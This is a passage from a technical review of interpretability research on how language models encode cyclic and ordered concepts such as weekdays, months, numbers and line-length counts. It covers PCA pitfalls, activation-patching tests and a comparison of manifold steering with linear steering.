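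For example, let the association be 1 for a month with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for months two apart, 0.1 for months three apart and 0 beyond that. Then *λ*₁ is 2.34, *λ*₂ is 1.10, and the others are all 0.4 or less. The circle accounts for 52 per cent of the total spread. The third and fourth components account for another 24 per cent, and a plot of those two would show the months going round twice, with January on top of July. This second pattern is worth looking for because it follows from the explanation and few people would expect it otherwise.

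Real months aren't interchangeable. December has Christmas, and "May" is also a verb, so both the symmetry and the circle can only be approximate.

A limited number of dimensions may also favour compact shapes. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces that fit into *d* dimensions can grow exponentially with *d*, as it does for single directions. But the exponent in their lower bound shrinks with the square of the subspace's dimension, so the exponent for planes is a quarter of that for lines. Their upper bound is far higher. If the true number is close to the lower bound, there is strong pressure to fit each concept into as few dimensions as possible, such as the two needed for a ring of twelve months.

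### Arcs and loops that mean very little

By the same mathematics, a PCA plot of an open sequence, such as temperatures, shows an arc whenever neighbouring values have similar activations, whatever the concept and whatever the model does with it. The last value in an open sequence doesn't join up with the first, so the leading waves complete about half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on from one end to the other. The first component runs from low to high, and the second goes down and comes back up. Plotted against each other, they form an arc.

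A random walk is an extreme case. Suppose a long walk takes *T* steps of equal length, each in a random direction, in a space of many thousands of dimensions. After *t* steps, the position along the *k*th principal component closely follows cos(*πkt*/*T*). The component's share of the variance is close to 6/(*π*²*k*²), which is 61 per cent for the first, 15 per cent for the second and 7 per cent for the third. Because cos 2*θ* equals 2 cos² *θ* − 1, a plot of the first two components shows a parabola. This smooth, ordered curve accounts for 76 per cent of the variance, although the only structure in the data is that each step starts where the previous one ended.

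This artefact comes more from interpretation than from the calculation. A random walk doesn't go in a straight line, and PCA correctly shows this. But almost any gradually changing sequence produces a curve of the same shape, so it would be a mistake to treat the curve as a meaningful object with its own particular shape. Several entries in the Llama catalogue, such as temperature and age, are ordered sequences with two ends, so a gentle bend in one of them tells us little by itself.

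A random walk can also produce a misleading loop. When its second and third components are plotted, the curve crosses itself, and the middle two-thirds of the steps form a closed loop in the correct order. Engels and colleagues plotted whichever components showed circles most clearly, usually the second and third. They had a good reason to leave out the first, which measured the feature's intensity. But in a random walk, the first component puts the steps in order from beginning to end, so a reader who suspects a false loop can check whether the omitted component sorts the values.

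Of the three GPT-2 rings, the one for years of the 20th century most needs that check. Days of the week and months repeat in a cycle, but 1900 doesn't follow 1999, and a long sequence with two ends can produce a loop in the second and third components. The ring could still be genuine, for instance if the model represents a year's position within its decade, which would fit the helix that Bhalla and colleagues report for years in Llama 3.1 8B.

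Two measurements help to tell a true cycle from a bent line. The first is the distance between the first and last values, measured in the full activation space instead of on the plot. In a true cycle these values are about as close as any two neighbours, while in a random walk they are usually far apart. The second is how the spread is divided among the components. In the months example, the shares come in equal pairs of 26, 26, 12 and 12 per cent, whereas in the random walk they fall steeply from 61 to 15 to 7 per cent.

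### Seven points and the gaps between them

A ring can be drawn through any seven points in a plane, so the evidence is in the order of the points around it. Ignoring starting point and direction, seven days can be arranged in a ring in 360 ways, so unrelated days would fall in calendar order about once in 360 tries. Twelve months can be arranged in nearly 20 million ways. Finding rings in calendar order in more than one model is therefore good evidence that those models place neighbouring days and months near each other.

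Showing that separate points arranged in a circle belong to a continuous one requires inputs whose meanings fall in the gaps between them. Engels and colleagues tested "very early" and "very late" days, then "morning" and "evening", with similar results. Their clusters from Mistral 7B also contained some unplanned in-between values. Tokens for the weekend fell between Saturday and Sunday, and seasons fell among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

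Even so, a mixture of two atoms can look much like a point on a curve. If the activation for "weekend" were half Saturday and half Sunday, it would lie on the straight line between them, at 90 per cent of the ring's radius. The midpoint between two neighbouring months would lie at 97 per cent. Noise can easily hide differences this small, and they can't distinguish the two explanations when the radius also varies with intensity, as it does in these plots. In-between values on a crowded ring therefore show that positions between the points have the right meaning, but not whether the model represents them with a curve or by blending the points on either side.

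The two possibilities give different shapes when there are only a few named points and many values between them. If three colour atoms were spaced evenly around a ring, an equal blend of any two would lie at only 50 per cent of the radius, so a wheel of hues that kept its full radius throughout would be hard to build from blends of three. With eight atoms, equal blends of neighbouring atoms already reach 92 per cent. An atomic account with enough atoms can approximate any curve as closely as the data can resolve.

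### A ring made from month atoms

Peng and colleagues use this flexibility to argue that manifolds are compatible with the atomic account. They reason that if atoms hold all the information in an activation, any shape that appears in the activations should also appear in the strengths of the atoms. They tested this on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google embedding model whose vectors have 3,072 numbers, using an SAE with 131,072 atoms.

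For dates, they gave the model the 366 strings from "January 1" to "December 31". They identified twelve atoms related to months and replaced each date's embedding with a list of twelve numbers, recording how strongly each atom was active. They then ran PCA on these lists.

The plot does not depend on the atoms' directions, because the code gives each atom its own axis at right angles to all the others, even if the atoms for January and February point in similar directions in the embedding space. Any shape in the plot must therefore come from how the atoms' strengths vary together. Peng and colleagues report that the twelve atoms recover the manifold of dates, and that eight colour atoms do the same for 374 colours given as hex codes.

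The ring in calendar order implies that at least some dates activate the atoms of neighbouring months as well as their own, or that the atoms' strengths are correlated in some similar way. The atoms therefore behave rather like cells in a population code. If each atom were active only on dates in its own month, always at the same strength, the code would consist of twelve points, all equally far apart, and PCA would find no preferred plane or order.

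Both sides can cite this result as support. A dozen ordinary atoms are enough to produce the ring, but their strengths evidently don't vary freely. The demonstration is evidence against the simple argument that a ring in a PCA plot refutes atoms, but it doesn't show that the atoms describe dates better than the ring does.

It is also more an illustration than a test, because Peng and colleagues chose the atoms and filtered the colours through what they call exploratory inspection. They picked the eight colour atoms from the 16 that were most often active on the colour data, leaving out atoms that seemed to respond to patterns in the hex codes. That exclusion is sensible, but there are 12,870 ways to choose eight atoms from 16, and a person who looks at plots while choosing will tend to pick a set that looks good. The filter removed pale and dark colours, reducing the set from 765 to 374.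 The remaining colours are mostly vivid hues, which most naturally form a wheel.

A further check makes it less likely that the colour atoms respond only to hex codes. Peng and colleagues searched about 90 million texts and 116,261 artworks for the inputs that most activated each colour atom. They present the top five texts and top five artworks for each atom as evidence that the atoms transfer to ordinary language and to images. The SAE's training data included none of the artworks. Top examples can make an atom look better than it is, though, because they leave out its weaker and possibly stranger responses, and the researchers don't offer them as a measure of how well the atoms perform in general.

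### Controls

Several easy checks would catch most of these problems. Perhaps the most valuable is to change the prompts. Engels and colleagues found the weekday plane in Mistral 7B by clustering atoms from an SAE trained on a large body of text. They then projected activations from 49 prompts of a different kind, such as "Two days from Monday is", onto the same plane, and the days again formed a circle. They had not chosen the plane to fit these prompts, so the result is much stronger evidence than a new PCA plot of the same activations would be.

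Shapes don't always transfer like this. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work in which Michael Hanna and colleagues found a U-shape in a language model's activations for numbers from 0 to 100. They showed it only for one set of prompts, and found that it had no causal role in the model's output. PCA also tends to produce a U-shape from any smooth sequence.

Shuffling the labels only changes the colours of a PCA plot, but it is a useful check when a circle has been fitted to labelled data. A linear map with an offset can send seven points in general position in six or more dimensions to the corners of a regular heptagon, in any of the 360 possible orders. A linear probe on thousands of dimensions can therefore fit a weekly cycle to the average activations for the seven days even if they are unrelated. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to five principal components before fitting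 circles for their later experiments, to avoid overfitting. Repeating the fit with the days in the wrong order shows whether such a precaution was enough.

For a supposed ring of months, the full set of checks would look like this:

| Control | What to do | What a real ring should show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out values | Find the plane and fit the ring without some of the months. Predict where those months should fall, and do the same for values such as "late May". | The new points land near their predicted places, in the full space as well as on the plot. |
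| Shuffled labels | Give the months random names and repeat every step that uses the names. | The true order fits far better than nearly all the shuffled ones. |
| Null data | Run the whole procedure on random walks and on random groups of atoms, including any choice of clusters or components by eye. | December is as close to January as other neighbours are to each other, the leading components come in nearly equal pairs, and the null data rarely match either result. |
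| Other prompts | Take sentences with different wording and purposes, and project them onto the plane already found. | The months appear in the same order around the same ring, with no refitting. |

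## Testing whether the model computes with the shape

GPT-2's activations contain rings of weekdays and months, but the model does about as well as random guessing on questions that require adding days or months. Engels and colleagues asked it 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. It got 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions right, while random guessing would get about 7 and 12. So a model can have a ring in its activations without being able to calculate with it. To find out whether a shape matters to the output, researchers have to change it while the model runs.

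### What a patching test needs

The usual test is patching, which replaces part of an activation with a value from another input. Suppose a model is asked which day comes two days after Monday, and it answers "Wednesday". If we replace its activation for "Monday" at one layer with its activation for "Thursday" and the answer becomes "Saturday", that activation must encode which day the question named.

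The patch copied the entire activation, so it doesn't test the shape. Testing a ring requires a prediction for each position on it. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Thursday should be three sevenths of the way round, at about 154 degrees. The researcher sets the ring's two coordinates to that point, without copying anything from a Thursday prompt, and does the same for the other days. If the ring is the right description, each angle should produce the answer predicted for it.

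The results also need baselines. Patching the whole layer shows how much replacing activations there usually affects the output. If even that has no effect, we can learn little from a failed ring patch. Patching along a single direction shows whether the extra dimensions are needed. For weekdays, a line is a weak baseline because flattening a ring onto it makes days from opposite sides overlap. For an open curve, such as the numbers from 0 to 99, a line can keep every value in order and might have all the same effects as the curve.

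Even a perfect result shows only that later layers get the day from the ring, not that they calculate by moving around it. They could instead convert each day to a number and add.

### Weekday and month arithmetic

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did better than GPT-2 on the same questions. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143 correctly. Oddly, neither model could do such sums when Engels and colleagues wrote them as explicit modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

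The researchers reduced the activations for the starting day to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a ring. They then moved each activation to the ring position of a different day and set everything outside the ring to its average over all the prompts. This removed any second copy of the original day that later layers might have used instead. Trying every other starting day or month gave 294 patches for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They scored each patch by comparing the logits of the old and new answers, which are the scores the model gives possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities.

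In the early layers, the ring patch worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components with those from another prompt, even though the ring lies within those five. But the comparison was uneven, because the ring patch also overwrote the rest of the activation, while the five-component patch left it in place, along with any information it still held about the original day. Both patches lost their effect around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token.

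The weekday ring that the researchers had found by clustering SAE atoms also passed the test. At layer 8 of Mistral, patches on this ring put the new answer's logit 2.01 above the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for a ring fitted to the weekday questions. When the researchers applied both rings to layer 6 without refitting them, the SAE ring still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted ring had practically no effect. The SAE ring therefore depended less on the layer it came from.

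They also moved Mistral's activation to about 2,000 points inside and outside the ring. The answer depended mainly on the angle, which a single line couldn't explain. But seven atoms pointing at the corners of a heptagon could explain it, because the plane would also divide into seven wedges if later layers measured the activation along each atom and picked the largest reading. The experiment shows that both dimensions matter, but not that the model treats the ring as continuous.

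### Adding numbers on a helix

Numbers don't repeat as weekdays do, but their last digits do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360, the activations after the first layer varied in waves that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. From 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose in roughly a straight line. They therefore modelled the activation for a number *a* as a fixed matrix times a list of nine numbers:

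*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The researchers included the period of 100 partly because we count in tens. A line and one ring make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and they call their version with four rings a generalized helix.

Adding on these rings is like moving the hands of a clock. On the ring with period 10, each unit takes 36 degrees, so 27 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, which is 72 degrees past a full turn, the position of 2. On the ring with period 100, each unit takes 3.6 degrees, and the two numbers add up to about 223 degrees, the position of 62. This ring gives the approximate size of the answer, which the rings with shorter periods make precise.

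To test the helix, the researchers gave the model a sum such as 14 + 35. They replaced the activation for 14 with the point that the helix predicts for 27, and measured how much the logit for 62 (27 + 35) rose. They repeated this for five other tasks. The table gives the average rise at the best layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Helix | Rings without the line | Polynomial | Nine principal components | Whole layer |
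|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

For addition, patching in the helix had more effect than patching in nine principal components of the real activation, and 86 per cent of the effect of patching in the whole layer. The polynomial, built from nine powers of *a*, had less than half the effect of the helix. A straight line is a special case of a polynomial, so it would presumably have done no better. The researchers also fitted a helix to the numbers in scrambled order, and patches from it had no useful effect. This makes it unlikely that the real helix worked only because nine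 terms can fit almost anything.

The helix did less well on the other tasks. It did worse than the principal components on three of the six, and no better than the polynomial on division by 5. The rings seem to matter a great deal for addition and subtraction, but Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the model may use something else in the same activations for other tasks.

They also traced the steps of addition in GPT-J. A few attention heads, which copy information between tokens, move the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs, which contain each layer's neurons and process each token separately, then build a helix for *a* + *b* in layers 14 to 18. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. The researchers suspect that the MLPs use the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they couldn't isolate that step. The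 evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

### Months that become numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified neurons that compute sums in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model also uses them in calculations with months.

A model could work out which month is six months after August in at least two ways. It could turn halfway round a ring of twelve months, from August to February, or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Patching the ring at the word "August" can't distinguish these methods, because both start by identifying the month.

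Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to locate the calculation. This method trains a small subspace so that patching it changes the answer in a specified way. They applied it separately to months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. In the three cyclic tasks, patching the starting value or the amount added just before the MLP of layer 18 gave the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time. After that MLP, patches to the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, and patches to the result worked nearly every time. The model therefore combines the two inputs at that point. But the researchers could not reliably find a ring for the resulting month at the last token in that layer, and one appeared only in layers 22 to 25.

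A trained subspace can produce the desired change even if the model doesn't normally use it, so patches between tasks are more convincing. When the researchers inserted the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. When they inserted the result for six months after August into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Over 60 per cent of the patches into addition prompts gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and none produced a month.

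Sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both mean March and would be the same point on a ring of twelve. Even for questions that the model gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch revealed the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. In those cases, the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Most of the layer 18 MLP's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of its total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all its *other* neurons to zero reduced it only to 86. The 28 fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron with period 10, for example, behaves the same way for seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June.

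So the model stores the starting month on the ring of months, but does the addition on rings suited to ordinary numbers. This qualifies Engels and colleagues' view that the weekday and month circles are the basic units of these calculations, although their work was on other models. It doesn't confirm the atomic account either, since most of the number rings still need two dimensions. An exception is the ring with period 2, which needs only one direction because its only positions are odd and even. When the researchers silenced the two neurons that write to this ring, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

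The number rings may not be the whole mechanism. To change the model's answers on the cyclic tasks using rings fitted to plain addition, the researchers had to enlarge the rings to ten times their usual radius. They also studied only forward addition in one model, and did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

### Counting characters to break a line

A model trained on many emails, code files and court rulings has had to predict where lines end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in text with a fixed line width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the line already has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. To predict this, it needs the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the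 next word, but the tokens don't come with character counts.

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations at each character count. The 150 averages follow a twisting curve, and it takes six principal components to capture 95 per cent of their variance. A single direction therefore doesn't fully describe them, even though a linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.985. Ten atoms from a dictionary of ten million cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count increases. Two or three neighbouring atoms together reproduce any point on the curve fairly closely.

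The researchers then changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. They did this in three neighbouring early layers and adjusted the preceding token to match. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers compared the six-dimensional patch with one that used the full average. It would have been useful to test the best single direction too, given how well the linear probe worked.

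They do explain mechanically why one direction would be awkward. An attention head uses dot products between transformed activations to select where to copy information from. If the count and the line width were single numbers, their product would grow with the count, without a peak near the end of the line. On a ring, a head can rotate one quantity until it matches the other. Suppose each character takes 2 degrees, so a width of 50 is at 100 degrees and a count of 42 is at 84. A head that rotates counts by 16 degrees gets its largest dot product, cos 0° = 1, when eight characters remain.

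That peak is too broad to be much use, because at a count of 30 the dot product is still cos 24°, or 0.91. If we add a second ring on which each character takes 12 degrees, the two dot products add up to 2 at a count of 42 but only 0.10 at a count of 30. This simplified example shows why a model can locate the end of a line more precisely when the curve also twists through extra dimensions.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has attention heads that work much like this. Each head twists the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for line width at a particular offset. A single head isn't enough. One head, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. But the outputs of about three heads with different offsets add up to a two-dimensional curve that separates all nearby values.

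The last step, determining whether the next word fits on the line, is simpler. Late in the model, it represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. When these representations are added, a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it would rank a random line-break position above a random other position 91 per cent of the time.

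The account also led to a new prediction, that inserting "@@" into the prose prompt would disrupt the line break. Some of the counting heads, which normally look back to the previous line break, also respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. The insertion did disrupt the line break. Most of 180 other two-character strings had a moderate effect, and the few that had a large one were mostly code symbols. Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to cause more disruption.

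The ten atoms are still a valid description. The researchers found the curve through them, and regard the atoms and the curve as descriptions of the same object, with the curve being the simpler one. The curve is itself partly a sum of straight pieces, because several heads in the first layer each write almost along one ray, and only the sum of their outputs is curved.

### The counting curve in open models

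T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of this work on models with public weights. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested how well models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families predicted the line breaks. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7 per cent correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8 per cent and Gemma 2 models got between 71 and 78 per cent. Training data therefore seems to matter more than size for this task.

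Most of the models had smooth curves ordered by character count, but they differed from Claude 3.5 Haiku in some ways. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found a good linear readout after the first layers, whereas in the open models the best layer ranged from 3 to 18. The open models' curves were also flatter. In Llama 3.1 8B, three components explained 97 per cent of the variance in the average activations, while in Haiku it took six to explain 95 per cent. T-Tech looked for dictionary atoms that peak at different counts in three of the models and found them in all three, although GPT-2's were less clean.

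The study used probes, PCA and sparse autoencoders but no patching, so it reproduces the shape but doesn't show that the models use it. How easily a probe can read position is evidently a poor guide to how well a model uses it. A linear probe for position reached an *R*² of 0.744 in Pythia-160m, which got only 36 per cent of line breaks right. The probe reached only 0.491 in a Gemma 3 model, although all the Gemma 3 models got at least 64 per cent right.

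Using a single line width also makes the curve ambiguous. The characters used and the characters remaining always add up to the same limit of 150, so the curve could represent either. T-Tech also report that the points turn steadily in one direction as the count rises, but the first two principal components of a random walk do this too, sweeping through about two thirds of a turn.

Gurnee and colleagues have shared diagrams of how atoms influence one another during line breaking in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. Repeating the six-dimensional patch in models like these, at several line widths, would test the original claim more directly.

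### Comparing numbers along a line

The title of *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, by Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), is a reply to the line-breaking study. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The model answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers. Its activations for the numbers follow a curve, visible in the first and third principal components at layer 13. The researchers investigated whether the model needs this curve to compare the numbers.

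The researchers used distributed alignment search to train a single direction, *u*, at the token where the first number ends. An activation's position along *u* rises roughly with the logarithm of the number, so the numbers are in order but unevenly spaced. The researchers then gave the model the numbers 12 and 61 and replaced only the activation's position along *u* with its value from a prompt containing 99 and 61. The model answered 12. Layers after the patch treated the first number as the larger one, and the model then wrote out the first number in the actual prompt. Such patches worked in 94 per cent of 400 new cases.

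Replacing the whole layer at the same token worked in only 7 per cent of cases. The whole-layer patch makes the same change along *u*, so something else it copies must cancel the effect. Hindupur and colleagues treat this patch as a reference point, not an upper limit. But a direction trained to change the answer might work partly by creating a combination that rarely occurs in the model, and they acknowledge that distributed alignment search can find such shortcuts.

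The evidence from the next layer is easier to interpret. One attention head copies the first number to the token where the second one ends, and writes it along a direction *v*₁. The second number already lies along another direction, *v*₂, and the two are almost perpendicular. The sum

*v*₁*f*₁(*y*₁) + *v*₂*f*₂(*y*₂)

is then a point in a plane, where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the numbers and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the functions that space them out. A straight boundary in this plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is.

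| What the researchers replaced | Success after changing the first number | Success after changing the second number |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ and *v*₂ separately | 0.675 | 0.885 |
| The plane that contains both | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| The whole of layer 14 | 0.825 | 0.985 |

These scores count an answer as correct if its first digit is correct. The plane does nearly as well as the whole layer, with only two of its 3,584 dimensions. When the entire number has to be correct, the last two figures in the right-hand column become 0.940 and 0.115, because the whole-layer patch often makes the model mix digits from different numbers. The researchers also moved the activation over a nine-by-nine grid in the plane, and the model's choice changed across the grid much as the straight boundary predicts. This test meets the requirement of a separate prediction for each position.

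The model compares the numbers in two steps. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to the numbers, or compare them, within limited ranges. Six neurons in layer 15 then combine the results into a signal for which number is larger. Freezing these twelve neurons so that they could not respond to the patch greatly reduced its effect. The researchers also froze twelve random neurons as a control. They found a similar arrangement for three numbers, where the model works out at the second and third numbers whether each is the largest so far. The evidence for this is weaker because patches often shifted the logits without changing the answer.

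Hindupur and colleagues claim that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, not that they are necessary. They didn't patch the curve itself, so they have shown that the line is enough for most of the effect, but not that it is a better description. The numbers in their patching experiments were also at least ten apart and started with different digits. Approximate size is enough to compare 61 with 99, but comparing 61 with 62 might need the finer resolution that Gurnee and colleagues give as a reason for curves.

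### Different tasks, different descriptions

The two studies agree more than one would expect from their opposing titles. The last step of line breaking is also a comparison, between the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, as in Qwen, the two quantities being compared lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates the outcomes. The strongly curved representation matters earlier, when attention heads detect a particular difference between the character count and the line width.

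Kantamneni and Tegmark's table shows something similar for a single concept, numbers. The rings matter for addition, where moving around a ring gives the last digit, but they offer no advantage over a polynomial for division by 5. The same activation can encode a number's approximate size along a line and its last digit on a ring, and later layers can use either. The right description may therefore depend on the task as well as the concept, and a claim such as "the model represents numbers as a helix" is incomplete unless it specifies the task.

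However, the evidence that the result depends on the task comes from different models and different baselines. A better test would patch the same curve and the same line in one model while it adds, compares distant numbers and compares close ones. If the curve worked better than the line only for addition and close comparisons, the dependence on the task would be hard to dispute.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

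In all these cases, a point's position along a line or around a ring carries the meaning. But in the onion-like recurrent networks that Lee and colleagues cite, the *size* of a contribution carries part of the meaning. These networks read tokens one at a time and keep a single running activation. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained them to repeat a sequence, and the smallest networks stored the token at each place in the sequence with a different order of magnitude.

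As a simplified example, let token A be the arrow (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and store the second token at a tenth of the strength of the first. The four possible sequences are then:

| Sequence | Activation | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| B, B | (0, 1.1) | B |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) | A |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) | B |
| A, A | (1.1, 0) | A |

All four points lie on a straight line, and the second token alternates between B and A along it. This means no weighted sum with a single threshold can read the second token. A network can still recover the token by identifying the larger contribution, subtracting that, and reading the remainder. Patching the coordinate for A would be a poor test because that coordinate holds information about both places in the sequence. Csordás and colleagues instead learned a scaling factor for each place and used these factors to predict and change the stored tokens.

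This is a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, but the networks were small and did only one task, and the larger of them learned linear representations. Today's language models also rescale their activations repeatedly, which makes it harder to distinguish many values by the length of the activation vector, as Gurnee and colleagues point out for character counts.

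## Steering along a curve or along a straight line

Researchers patch activations to find out what a model uses. They also change activations to make a model behave differently, for instance to refuse fewer harmless requests. If concepts lie on curves, following the curve should give better control than pushing in a straight line. Several groups tested this in 2026.

### The short cut through the middle

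Linear steering adds a multiple of one vector to an activation, turning *x* into *x* + *αs*. In the usual method, contrastive activation addition, *s* is the average activation over examples that show a behaviour minus the average over examples that don't. The number *α* sets the strength, and every input gets the same *s*.

Manifold steering needs a fitted curve. Let *c*(*u*) be the point on the curve at position *u*, such as an angle on a ring. To go from *u*₀ to *u*₁, let *t* run from 0 to 1:

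- along the curve: *c*((1 − *t*)*u*₀ + *tu*₁)
- along the straight line: (1 − *t*)*c*(*u*₀) + *tc*(*u*₁)

Steering along a curve averages positions on the curve, while steering along a straight line averages the activations themselves. For example, the points (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) are 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint along the curve is at 60 degrees, (0.5, 0.87), which is still at distance 1 from the centre. The midpoint of the straight line is (0.25, 0.43), at distance 0.5. For points *θ* degrees apart, the straight line's midpoint is at distance cos(*θ*/2) from the centre. If the weekdays are evenly spaced around the circle, this distance is 0.90 for neighbouring days, 0.62 for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart. On a circle of months, January and July are opposite each other, so the line between them passes through the centre.

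The off-manifold argument against linear steering is that if a model's activations for weekdays all lie near the ring, later layers may never have received one near the centre during training, so they may not handle it sensibly. This argument is incomplete for a flat ring, because the point (0.25, 0.43) is still at an angle of 60 degrees. If later layers respond mainly to the angle, as Engels and colleagues found in Mistral 7B, even the straight path should pass through the days in between, in order.

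*Why Steering Works* (2026) expresses the argument as a formula. It assumes that activations normally lie on or near a surface, and that a model's general ability declines as steering moves an activation away from that surface. The decline is slow where the steering line runs parallel to the surface and fast where the line cuts across it.

The formula doesn't specify the surface's shape, and an atomic account would also have such a surface. If an atom for cheerfulness never exceeds a strength of 5 in ordinary text, an activation with a strength of 50 is outside the range that ordinary text produces, just as the centre of the ring is. Garbled text under strong steering is therefore not evidence that a concept's representation is curved.

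### From one day to another in fifty steps

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple sums about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the last token's activations for each correct answer, reduced the averages to 64 principal components, and fitted a spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through every average. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, each represented as the probabilities of the possible answers plus one probability for everything else.

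They then took 16 prompts, moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. They defined the distance between two lists of probabilities *p* and *q* as −log Σ√(*pᵢqᵢ*), which is zero if the lists are identical. The table gives the total over the 50 steps.

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
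| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight path strayed about 2.8 times as far as the curve on average. For weekdays, both distances are small. The straight path's average of 0.019 per step is about the difference between giving an answer a 90 per cent chance and a 76 per cent chance. The curve's average corresponds to 90 and 82 per cent. But averaging over a whole path hides what happens in the middle, where the straight path made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any single answer. Along the curve, the answers changed in order.

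A spline from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should give those answers in order, whatever lies between the averages. The jumps on the straight path also fit an atomic account, because if each day has its own atom, a straight line from Monday to Thursday blends those two days' atoms and never activates Tuesday's. A better comparison for the curve would be a chain of straight segments from each day's average to the next. If the chain did as well as the spline, that would suggest that passing through the right points matters more than following a smooth curve.

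The comparison was also uneven because curve steering replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while linear steering replaced the whole activation. This difference could account for some of the probability on unrelated tokens.

A reverse experiment avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a straight path in activation space and adjusted it until the outputs followed the output curve. They did not use the activation curve, but the adjusted paths still bent towards it. Their fit to the activation curve (*R*²) was between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight paths. For three of the tasks, a small penalty kept activations on the path about as long as those at its ends, which by itself discourages a short cut through the middle. The weekday search had no such penalty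 and still reached an *R*² of 0.77.

The researchers also tried a structure that the model could not have learned in training. They assigned 25 arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words across it. The average activations for the squares formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the model's predictions along a row of the grid, and steering along the other moved them along a column. Straight paths again produced jumps. The researchers supplied the grid positions when they fitted the sheet, so the experiment shows that the sheet is useful for control once someone knows the layout, but it doesn't show that the method can discover the layout.

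They found a similar contrast in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along the straight path, the car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, while along the curve it moved smoothly uphill.

### Steering an expected number

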